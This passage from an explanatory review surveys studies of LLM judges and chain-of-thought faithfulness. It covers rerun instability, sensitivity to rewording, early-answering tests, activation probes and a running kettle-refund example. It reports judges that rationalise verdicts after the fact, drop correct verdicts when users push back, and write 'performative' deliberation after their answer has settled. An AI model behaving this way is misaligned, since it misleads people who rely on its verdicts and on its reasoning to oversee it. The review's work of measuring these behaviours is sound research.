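Shergadwala argues that the judges made up word counts to support a "yes" they had already settled on. The scores are also consistent with bad counting. If a judge's estimates for a 170-word review range from 150 to 192, all of them are under the 200-word limit, so an honest judge would answer "yes" every time. Reviews close to 200 words could distinguish the two explanations. A judge that counted badly but honestly would change its verdict on some runs, while one that had already settled on "yes" would keep reporting counts under 200. The paper does not report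 results for such reviews separately.

The low scores for tone are weaker evidence of a problem than the low scores for word counts. For questions about tone, the program compared whole assertions and used a strict threshold, so it could count a reworded reason as a new one. A judge that cites the verb "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next may also have found two good reasons for the same verdict. The near-perfect agreement between verdicts is less impressive than it looks, because almost every text passed on many questions. On one question, the verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52.

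Even so, explanations can vary a great deal between runs of the same prompt while the verdict stays the same. A changed explanation after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change, unless the change is larger than the variation between repeated runs.

*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large that baseline can be. Its researchers had a DeepSeek model answer 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times, and answers to the same question had an average cosine similarity of 0.664. That is a drift of 0.17 in the label study's units, about the same as the 0.13 to 0.18 that Tapwal and colleagues found after padding a summary or making it more confident. Similarity was 0.199 lower for questions that asked for a justification, which adds about 0.1 to the drift. This is not a proper control, because the task and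 model were different and the embeddings and sampling settings may have been too. But it shows that a drift of 0.15 could be ordinary variation.

### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Verdicts are sometimes less stable than they were in the human resources tests. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) kept the judge's version fixed, set the temperature to zero and asked it ten times per prompt which of two answers was better. In a pilot with 50 prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed 6.4% of the time on average. All ten verdicts were the same on 40 prompts, but on the other ten prompts, two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time.

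A full study with 5,000 comparisons gave a similar result of 4.9%, and 12.5% of comparisons changed verdict at least once. The rate varied between judges, from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Ayyagari suspects this happens because cloud services process many requests together, which can slightly alter a model's arithmetic, but did not test this.

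Small differences in arithmetic should matter most when a judge is almost evenly split. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) supports this with a test of Jev, a judge that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on the same answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

This probably explains much of the contrast with Shergadwala's results. Checking whether a review contains a required phrase is rarely a close call, but choosing the better of two good answers often is. The difference also affects how to interpret the result of editing a prompt. A verdict that changes on a close call might also have changed on a rerun without the edit. If the verdict holds on an easy case, the edit may have had no chance of changing it, even if the explanation mentions the edit prominently.

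### Rewording the question

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of rewording against each judge's agreement with itself. They collected 880 items with human labels and wrote instructions that differ only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each of 25 judges saw every item under two wordings, twice each. The researchers then calculated

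ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts,

where JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score. A value of −0.05 means that rewording lowers agreement by five percentage points more than a rerun does.

| Task | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | −0.057 |
| Choose the response people preferred | −0.045 |
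| Choose the more relevant passage | −0.034 |

Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers did not treat them as independent. With that adjustment, only the effects for coherence and correctness clearly exceeded 0.02, the smallest effect they considered important. Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, which allows a judge's ratings to vary in more ways. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074.

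An inconsistent judge can still have a small ΔJSS. On coherence, one measurement of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a ΔJSS of just −0.002, but only because the judge was already inconsistent, agreeing with itself on 63% of identical prompts and 63% of reworded ones. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, always agreed with itself on identical prompts but on only 67% of reworded ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where a judge's agreement with itself is below 90%.

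The measure can also hide small shifts that affect many items. If *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* are the probabilities of verdict *k* under the two wordings, the expected value for an item is

ΔJSS = −½ Σ<sub>k</sub> (*p<sub>k</sub>* − *q<sub>k</sub>*)².

Suppose new wording lowers the chance of "yes" from 60% to 40% on every item. The score is then −½(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.04. A judge that always gives the same verdict to the same prompt would also score −0.04 if the new wording reversed its verdict on 4% of items.

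*JudgeSense* covers only verdicts, but the same subtraction would work for explanations. Researchers could run both prompts twice, measure the distance between explanations from different prompts, and subtract the average distance between explanations from the same prompt. Tapwal's study would need a comparison like this to show that the labels themselves changed the explanations.

### Changing the criteria

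A judge's verdict shouldn't change when its instructions are merely reworded, but sometimes it should change when the criteria do. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and ran each set twice. When the criteria prioritised accuracy, the share of prompts with a changed outcome was 6.7 percentage points higher than between identical runs. The overall score barely moved, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. When the judge was asked for a verdict without reasoning, the figure was 28.2 points, but that setup also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the cause.

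An effect of 6.7 points may be the right size. If the more accurate answer was usually already the better one, prioritising accuracy should change few verdicts, even if every explanation now mentions accuracy.

Reversing a criterion is a stricter test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a model reverse the meaning of each criterion for judging medical answers, and left the answers unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have switched between "pass" and "fail" every time, but it kept its verdict in 83.2% of cases when the answers came from one model and 67.8% when they came from another.

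Some of those unchanged verdicts may be correct, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. If a criterion requires the correct dose of a drug and its reverse requires a wrong dose, an answer that gives no dose fails both. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but don't say how many pairs an answer could fail in this way. Such cases would have to be very common to account for most of the failures. In a related test, the researchers kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of pairs, which suggests that it was often insensitive to whether the answer met the criterion.

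### Pushing back on a verdict

Judges that give the same verdict on every rerun may still abandon it when someone objects. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compare 100 pairs of answers. When they repeated the prompt, 2 of the 200 verdicts changed, and when they neutrally asked the judges to reconsider, none did. They then argued for the answer the judge had rejected, by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed or giving reasons. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% when the challenge cited experts.

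In another version of the test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for regardless of the judge's first verdict, so they sometimes argued for the answer the judge had already picked. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but their final verdicts matched the researchers' answer only 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request. The judges seem to have treated the challenge as a sign that their first verdict was wrong, whichever answer the challenge supported.

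The Reveal-After condition may have had a similar effect. Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs under the Flip labels, and in all 1,000 when it saw the Truth labels from the start. But when Tapwal and colleagues showed it the Flip labels first and then revealed the Truth labels, it changed 76% of its verdicts. The Truth labels alone can't explain these changes, since the model always chose summary 1 when it saw only those labels. Revealing that the earlier labels were wrong may have acted as a cue that the verdict was wrong too.

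When the judges in Dutta and Moharir's study reversed a verdict, their new explanations overlapped little with the old ones, averaging 0.23 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. The researchers see this as a sign of post-hoc rationalisation. But an explanation for the opposite verdict should look different, and they do not report how much repeated explanations of the same verdict overlap. The reversals themselves are better evidence that the judges were not correcting mistakes. Where human preferences were available, the judges reversed 54% of their wrong verdicts but also 45% of their right ones. Because most of the original verdicts were right, 64% of the reversals made the verdict worse.

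### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

If judges write explanations to fit their verdicts, one remedy is to make them record the evidence first. In Tapwal and colleagues' Proof-Before-Preference method, a judge comparing summaries first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each, with supporting quotations. It may not state a preference in the notes or edit them later. It then uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the totals determine the verdict.

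This made verdicts much less sensitive to labels. The five judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of pairs without labels, and the range was almost identical with either set of labels. Under a simpler method, which asked the judges to consider the same four criteria before deciding, they declared ties in 71% to 84% of pairs without labels but only 8% to 22% with the Truth labels. Explanations also changed less under the remedy. When the researchers padded a summary or made its wording more confident, the drift was 0.08 to 0.11, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 under the simpler method.

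The judges often declared a tie, which is usually the right verdict for near-identical summaries. But a judge that nearly always declares a tie will have stable verdicts and similar explanations whether or not it uses its notes well. The results therefore do not show that judges using the remedy would still identify the better summary when one is clearly better.

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) tested a similar method on three datasets of human judgments, with 24,000 judgments by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The model wrote the evidence in one call without choosing a winner, then chose a winner from those notes in a later call without seeing the original answers. The verdicts matched human preferences less often than under standard judging and depended more on the order of the answers. Asking for criteria and evidence in a single call gave results close to standard judging. The worse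 results therefore seem to come from freezing the notes and hiding the answers, probably because the notes leave out details that matter in a comparison. Tapwal's prompt still included both summaries when the judge assigned its scores, so the judge could have reread them.

Another way to test how much an explanation contributes is to leave it out. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared how consistent judges were when they wrote a detailed explanation before the verdict and when they gave only a verdict. On easier items, most were less consistent without the explanation. On harder items, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved slightly. Explaining first seems to help weaker judges be consistent, but some strong judges may not need it. Because the comparison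 uses overall consistency, it can't show whether leaving out the explanation changed individual verdicts.

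## Cutting the reasoning short to see when the answer settles

The transcript of the kettle decision doesn't show when the model settled on "decline". It may have done so before it wrote anything, or only in the last sentence. *Early answering*, also called forced answering, helps narrow down when this happened. Researchers cut the reasoning off partway, make the model answer at once, and compare that answer with the one it gave after the full reasoning. If the two match, the model probably did not need the removed sentences to reach its answer.

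The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the prompt normally, and save the reasoning and the final answer.
2. Cut the reasoning back to nothing, then to its first sentence, then to its first two, and so on.
3. After each cut, add words that end the reasoning and start the answer, such as "The final answer is", and record what the model writes next.
4. Count how often these forced answers match the final one at each point.

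Suppose that after the manager's edit, the model writes four sentences about the kettle: "The policy allows returns within 30 days. This return comes after 41. The customer has been with the shop for nine years, which counts in their favour. The policy makes no exception for loyal customers." If the reasoning is cut off before the third sentence, the forced answer is "decline". Adding the third sentence, about loyalty, changes it to "approve", and adding the fourth changes it back to "decline".

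The manager then repeats the test on 20 requests, each with four sentences of reasoning. The results, again invented, are:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers that match the final one | 60% | 65% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

On a graph, these figures form a rising curve, and the area between the curve and 100% gives a single score. The distance to 100% is 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.05 and 0 at the five points. Averaging each pair of neighbours, and then averaging the four results, gives

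(0.375 + 0.275 + 0.125 + 0.025) / 4 = 0.20.

The score would be 0 if every forced answer matched the final one, and close to 1 if none matched until the reasoning was complete. A low score suggests post-hoc reasoning. The left end of the curve needs careful interpretation, because if the model ends up declining 12 of the 20 requests, guessing "decline" every time would match 60% of the final answers.

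### The original tests

Lanham and colleagues introduced early answering in 2023. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, with an average length of four sentences. The table gives the model's accuracy and the area scores for early answering and for a companion test with inserted mistakes.

| Questions | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
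|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59%, 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82%, 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88%, 90% |
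| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the last three sets, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. Answers can depend on the reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the area score was the second highest, so the reasoning must have changed many answers for the worse as well as for the better.

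In the companion test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. A changed answer shows that the model was using its reasoning, but an unchanged answer could mean that the model either ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it.

The researchers also tested for two other ways in which reasoning could mislead a reader. When they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy was no higher than when the model answered directly, so the benefit of reasoning did not come from extra computation alone. When they had a model paraphrase the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the exact wording did not carry hidden information.

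Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, reasoning changed fewer answers as the models got larger and the sums got easier.

### Longer chains of thought

Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, which leaves much more room for an answer to settle early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort, to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The table gives the share of cases in which the forced answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end.

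| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choose a software tool | 87–99% |
| Write a search query | 54–88% |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 50–68% |
| Solve a maths problem with a numerical answer | 8–31% |

The paper's headline figure is for Qwen3-4B, whose answers changed in only 32% of queries. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because the model almost never changed its choice of tool but changed about four-fifths of its numerical answers.

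To date the moment when an answer settles, Datta and colleagues look for the last change. If *A*<sub>i</sub> is the forced answer after sentence *i*, the last change comes after sentence

*t*\* = max { *i* : *A*<sub>i</sub> ≠ *A*<sub>i+1</sub> }.

For the kettle, *t*\* is 3, so the answer settled only with the final sentence, even though the model would have said "decline" at the start. The researchers treat brief reversals like this as noise, and in a second analysis they count a new answer only if it lasts for several sentences. That analysis would ignore the "approve" and place the kettle decision before the first sentence. Ignoring brief reversals makes sense for estimating how much reasoning a model could skip. When studying the effect of a prompt edit, though, it could discard the evidence that matters, because the reversal came exactly where the reasoning took up the customer's loyalty.

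Other studies also find that models keep reasoning long after their answer last changes. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, forced Qwen3.5-9B to give an answer every 2,048 tokens. On two large sets of problems, 54% and 64% of the thinking came after the answer had stopped changing. *Settle* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B reached a correct answer early and kept it in 88% of its attempts at a set of competition maths problems. It typically reached that answer about a fifth of the way through its reasoning.

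The point at which an answer settles can be identified only in hindsight. When Lorup stopped the model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the problems. An answer could therefore stay the same for more than 4,000 tokens and still contain an error that further reasoning would have fixed. The later reasoning serves as a check, although it usually reveals no error.

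Lorup also retrained the model on its own shortest correct solutions. The model then used about a third fewer tokens with nearly the same accuracy, and 86% of the reasoning it cut had come after the answer stopped changing. However, when both versions could think for up to 80,000 tokens, the retrained one solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems, so some of the later reasoning was needed.

An early correct answer may not last. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models could often answer arithmetic problems correctly straight from the prompt. They became less accurate when forced to answer partway through their reasoning, and were consistently right only near the end. The paper concludes that the information was available early but the model had not settled on the answer.

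### Measuring probabilities instead of matches

Counting matches has the same weakness as a flip rate, since it ignores any change that leaves the most likely answer in place. A finer version of early answering records the log-probability of the final answer after each cut. The difference between one cut and the next shows how much each sentence contributed. When only two answers are in play, researchers can subtract one log-probability from the other:

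Δ*L*<sub>i</sub> = log *P*<sub>i</sub>(final answer) − log *P*<sub>i</sub>(other answer)

Suppose the probability of "decline" is 60% before any reasoning, 90% after two sentences and 99% after four. The reasoning turns a weak preference into near-certainty, and Δ*L* (with natural logarithms) rises from 0.4 to 2.2 to 4.6. The area score is still 0, as if the reasoning were redundant, because the forced answer is "decline" throughout.

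Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the model's preferred answer after each sentence, without the logarithm. They rescaled it so that 0 is the model's confidence without reasoning (*p*<sub>0</sub>) and 1 is its confidence after all *n* sentences:

(*p*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / (*p*<sub>n</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)

For GPT-OSS-20B, most values were close to 0 or 1. The largest jump at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence where this jump occurs the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model. A version of Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

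These figures show when the answer forms in cases where reasoning helps. The researchers dropped every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning or gained little confidence from it, so the figures don't measure how often the model commits to an answer before reasoning.

A sudden jump may also come from the sentence that states the answer, even when the model made the key inference earlier. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a maths problem in which the internal signal for the answer became strong only when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16". The earlier step that contained the inference barely affected the signal. The paper suggests that such readings may track the word for the answer rather than the model's knowledge of the solution.

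### Reasoning Theater

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined early answering with two other methods to see whether models keep deliberating on the page after they have an answer. They ran DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One was a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall. The other was GPQA-Diamond, which consists of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

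- Forced answering: the same model had to choose an option at once.
- A probe: a small classifier predicted the answer from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each word and layer. The probe could give more weight to some words than to others, which was essential, since simpler probes did little better than chance.
- An outside reader: another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and said which answer it had reached, or "N/A" if it had not reached one.

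On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the outside reader could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at more similar rates.

Boppana and colleagues quantified this by measuring how steeply each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed, then taking the difference between the outside reader's slope and each other method's.

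| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answers against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the reader's accuracy rises faster than the probe's throughout, a score of 0.417 means that it gains roughly 42 percentage points more from start to end, so the probe began with a large lead and the reader's accuracy slowly caught up. A score near 0 means that the two rose in parallel. The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, which still had a sizeable gap on GPQA-Diamond.

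Boppana and colleagues call reasoning with a large gap *performative*, because the model keeps writing as if it had not reached an answer. In one example, R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% before the reasoning began, and it did not change as R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

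"Performative" suggests an audience, and the experiment gives no evidence of one. The outside reader was told to say "N/A" unless the text was enough to predict the answer, so the gap measures how long the model takes to reveal its answer in writing. A careful person who is sure of an answer may also go through the alternatives before stating it.

The researchers compared R1 with four smaller models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On MMLU, the probe could detect the answer earliest in the full-size R1 and latest in the smallest model, with little difference among the three in between. The smaller models also had smaller gaps between the probe and the reader in the first half of their reasoning. This fits what Lanham and colleagues found in 2023. Larger models can answer more questions without reasoning, so they need less reasoning on the same questions.

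#### Backtracking

A model that was only acting out its deliberation might write "wait, let me reconsider" even when its answer was never in doubt. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* says that backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but the detailed results show a weaker pattern. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These responses still contained about 2 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest.

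Their timing is even less clear. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in writing shortly after the probe's confidence shifted as at other times. This pattern was absent on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also varied considerably with window length.

In one case, reasoning did overturn a confident answer. R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. Its reasoning at first pointed to the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

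#### Stopping early

The probe's confidence was well calibrated, so when it was 80% confident it was right about 80% of the time. Boppana and colleagues therefore tested it as a signal to stop reasoning. According to the abstract, this saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In the detailed results, R1 saved 68% and 50% respectively, and kept 97% of its original performance on both. Because R1 lost so little by stopping early, it did not need most of its later reasoning on those questions, though the 3% loss again suggests that it sometimes did.

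### When the last line gives the answer away

Many chains of thought end with a line such as "The answer is 24". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that this line can distort tests that corrupt the reasoning. The experiments used worked solutions to school maths problems. When Garcia put errors into the last third of each solution, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, fell from 97% to 21%. Errors in the first or middle third did not lower accuracy. Taken alone, these results could suggest that the model relied on the final steps of the calculation.

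Garcia then removed the answer line and kept the rest of the solution. Errors in the last third now lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, from 96% to 92%, about a nineteenth of the earlier drop. The ratio is imprecise because the second drop is so small (out of 300 answers, 18 got worse and 6 got better), but the reduction is very large. Errors in the middle third now lowered accuracy the most, by about 6 points.

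In a further experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the final answer line separately and found that the model mostly copied the answer line. It was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was faulty but the answer line was correct, and 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong.

Larger models were much less likely to follow an answer line that contradicted correct reasoning. Qwen 2.5 did so in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The problem may be minor for frontier models, which Garcia did not test.

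Garcia presents one of these comparisons as a rerun of the 2023 mistake test by Lanham and colleagues. But that test used multiple-choice questions, and the model wrote the rest of the reasoning after each inserted mistake, including any answer line, whereas Garcia kept the rest of each solution fixed. Garcia's result is a good reason to distrust tests that corrupt finished solutions, but it doesn't overturn the 2023 scores.

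A related weakness of early answering is that a model forced to answer may simply repeat an answer already stated in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues note that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps, so a jump at the end of the curve could reflect copying. Researchers can avoid this by looking only at the curve before the first sentence that states the answer.

Garcia also cut reasoning short while small models were writing it. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 1.5% of 200 problems with no reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with its full reasoning. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% after the first step, and a model with 7 billion parameters did about the same. The models had not committed to these answers in advance, which is what we would expect for sums that take several steps. The test gives less evidence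 about whether the answers settled halfway through.

### What a forced answer can mean

A forced answer shows that the model can reach an answer from the text so far, but not that it had already done so. Someone interrupted halfway through reading the kettle request and asked whether 41 is more than 30 would answer correctly without having considered the question before. A model may likewise work out an easy answer only when it has to give one, which makes the answer appear to settle earlier than it did. This error matters less if the goal is only to learn whether the rest of the reasoning was necessary.

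Forcing an early answer can also err in the opposite direction, making the model's answer seem to settle later than it did. Reasoning that breaks off mid-argument and jumps to an answer is unusual input for a model, which may respond with a worse answer than the one it had already reached. Boppana and colleagues suggest this as a reason why forced answers were less accurate than the probe in the smaller R1 models.

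Cutting reasoning off without forcing an answer causes a different problem, because it can make thinking look more helpful than it is. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model usually said to walk, which is wrong because the car has to be there. In a first run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to reduce the rate of wrong answers, to as low as 45% with some prompts, but the limit had cut off 31 responses before they reached an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rate was 85–100%, and the apparent benefit was gone.

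Even if the test correctly finds when the answer settled, an early answer may only mean that the question was easy. On ARC Easy, the model in the 2023 study was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so there was almost nothing for reasoning to change. The same could be true of refund requests that a firm rule decides.

### Running the test before and after an edit

In Jo's experiment, two of the five system prompts added the fact that the car was in the user's driveway, yet the model still recommended walking in 85–100% of runs. Unlike the answer in the kettle case, this one was clearly wrong. Early answering could help explain why the new fact made no difference, but Jo did not use it.

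The model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so even an answer forced before any reasoning already reflects an edit to the prompt. But the reasoning may not address the edit until after the answer has settled. To check for this, the manager would need to force answers throughout the reasoning for both the original and the edited prompt, with several reruns of each.

Suppose the probability of "decline" is 99% from the start with both prompts, and stays at 99% when the model writes that nine years count in the customer's favour. Then the answer had settled before the reasoning mentioned loyalty, and mentioning it had no effect. If the probability instead falls to 70% at that sentence and recovers when the model notes that the policy has no exceptions, the model did give loyalty some weight, even though the transcript could be identical to the one in the first case.

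Nobody appears to have published this full comparison. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*. They added an opinion to each question, such as "A Stanford professor suggests" followed by an option the model had not chosen. They measured Δ*L* between the original answer and the suggested one at ten points in the reasoning of three small open models. When the models kept their original answer both with and without reasoning, Δ*L* favoured that answer throughout. In other cases, Δ*L* favoured the suggestion at first and returned to favouring the original answer as the models reasoned.

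This second group shows that an answer can also survive an edit because the reasoning reverses the edit's effect. Without reasoning, Qwen-2.5-7B adopted the professor's wrong suggestion on 84% of the objective questions it had originally answered correctly. With reasoning, it did so on only 21%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the rate rose from 16% to 25% with reasoning.

The curves are weaker evidence than they look. Feng and colleagues sorted the cases by the answers the models gave with and without reasoning, which largely determines where each group's curve starts and ends. They did not track the reasoning from the original prompts in the same way, so we can't tell how much of each curve is due to the opinion. Where reasoning reversed the effect, the text most often did not mention the opinion at all, so these cases are mostly not acknowledged edits.

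Another approach moves the reasoning from one prompt to the other. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a misleading sentence to medical questions and selected 40 cases in which a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 gave the wrong answer without mentioning the sentence. They cut each chain of thought at regular intervals, placed the first part after the original question, and had the model finish it 30 times. Because the misleading sentence was no longer in the prompt, it could influence the answer only through the reasoning already written.

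When the added sentence was a false medical claim, the wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning. When the sentence only asserted the wrong answer, this happened almost three-quarters of the way through. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not compare these results with reasoning from unedited questions, so the later point may partly reflect when the model normally commits to an answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) used a similar method with hints and found that their influence usually built up gradually, with no single decisive sentence.

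Both studies began with answers that had changed, but the same method would work for the kettle refund, where the answer stayed the same. The manager could take the reasoning through the sentence about loyalty, place it after the original prompt, and see whether the model approves the refund more often than when it continues its original reasoning from a similar point.

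## Answers readable in a model's activations before it reasons

Early answering makes a model give an answer it may not have reached by itself. Researchers can avoid this by examining the model's activations without changing the text. If a probe can predict the kettle decision from the activations at the last word of the prompt, information about the decision was present before the model wrote any reasoning. It is harder to establish whether the model had already made the decision.

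### How the probe works

Cox and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave a model 500 yes-or-no questions, let it reason, and noted each final answer. For every question, they also saved the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last thing the model read before it began to write. They averaged the activations for the questions that ended in "yes", did the same for those that ended in "no", and subtracted:

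*w* = *μ*<sub>yes</sub> − *μ*<sub>no</sub>

Researchers call this a difference-of-means probe. The result *w* is a list of numbers that gives the direction from the average "no" activations to the average "yes" activations. A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activations *x* and *w*, which is higher when the two point in more similar directions.

Suppose the refund model had only two activations per layer, averaging (4, 1) before approvals and (1, 3) before refusals. Then *w* is (3, −2). A new request with activations (3, 1) scores 0.61 and one with (1, 2) scores −0.12, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to be approved.

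The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) measures how good such a ranking is. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two approved requests score 0.6 and 0.4, and two declined ones score 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair an approved request with a declined one, and the approved request scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

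A high AUC shows that the activations predict the answer, but not that this part of them causes it. To test for cause, researchers add the same direction to the activations while the model writes, which is a form of activation steering:

*x*′ = *x* + *αw*

The size of *α* sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is towards "yes" or "no". The direction has some influence on the answer if pushing along it changes more answers than an equally large push in an unrelated direction.

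### Yes-or-no questions in five small models

Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models and their average gain in accuracy from reasoning.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 1 point |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0 points |
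| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 9 points |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 10 points |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything. The researchers shuffled which option was "A" and which was "B", so the probe must have picked up the meaning of the answer rather than its letter. The AUCs are for the best layer in each model, so they slightly overstate the probe's performance.

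Cox and colleagues point out that the probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped the most, and infer that the models work out those answers while they reason. But the probe's performance was only loosely related to how much reasoning helped. Reasoning helped about as much with sport as with logic, yet the average AUC was 0.91 for sport and 0.75 for logic. On the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained far more from reasoning than any other model (from 65% to 90%), but it also had the highest AUC.

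A low AUC doesn't show that a model needs its reasoning either. The probe's AUC for Qwen 2.5 3B on the logic task was only 0.690, but when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, it still gave all 50 of the correct answers they tested. The model could reach those answers from the prompt, even though the probe could not reliably predict them from its activations at the colon.

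To see what the direction represents, the researchers converted it into words with the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word. The top words included "impossible" for anachronisms, and "unacceptable" and "prohibited" for social judgments. Many of the other words were meaningless fragments, but the readable ones suggest that the probe detects a general judgment about the question, from which the answer follows. In the kettle case, a probe might detect something like "too late" and predict "decline" from that.

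### Why a linear probe works at this position

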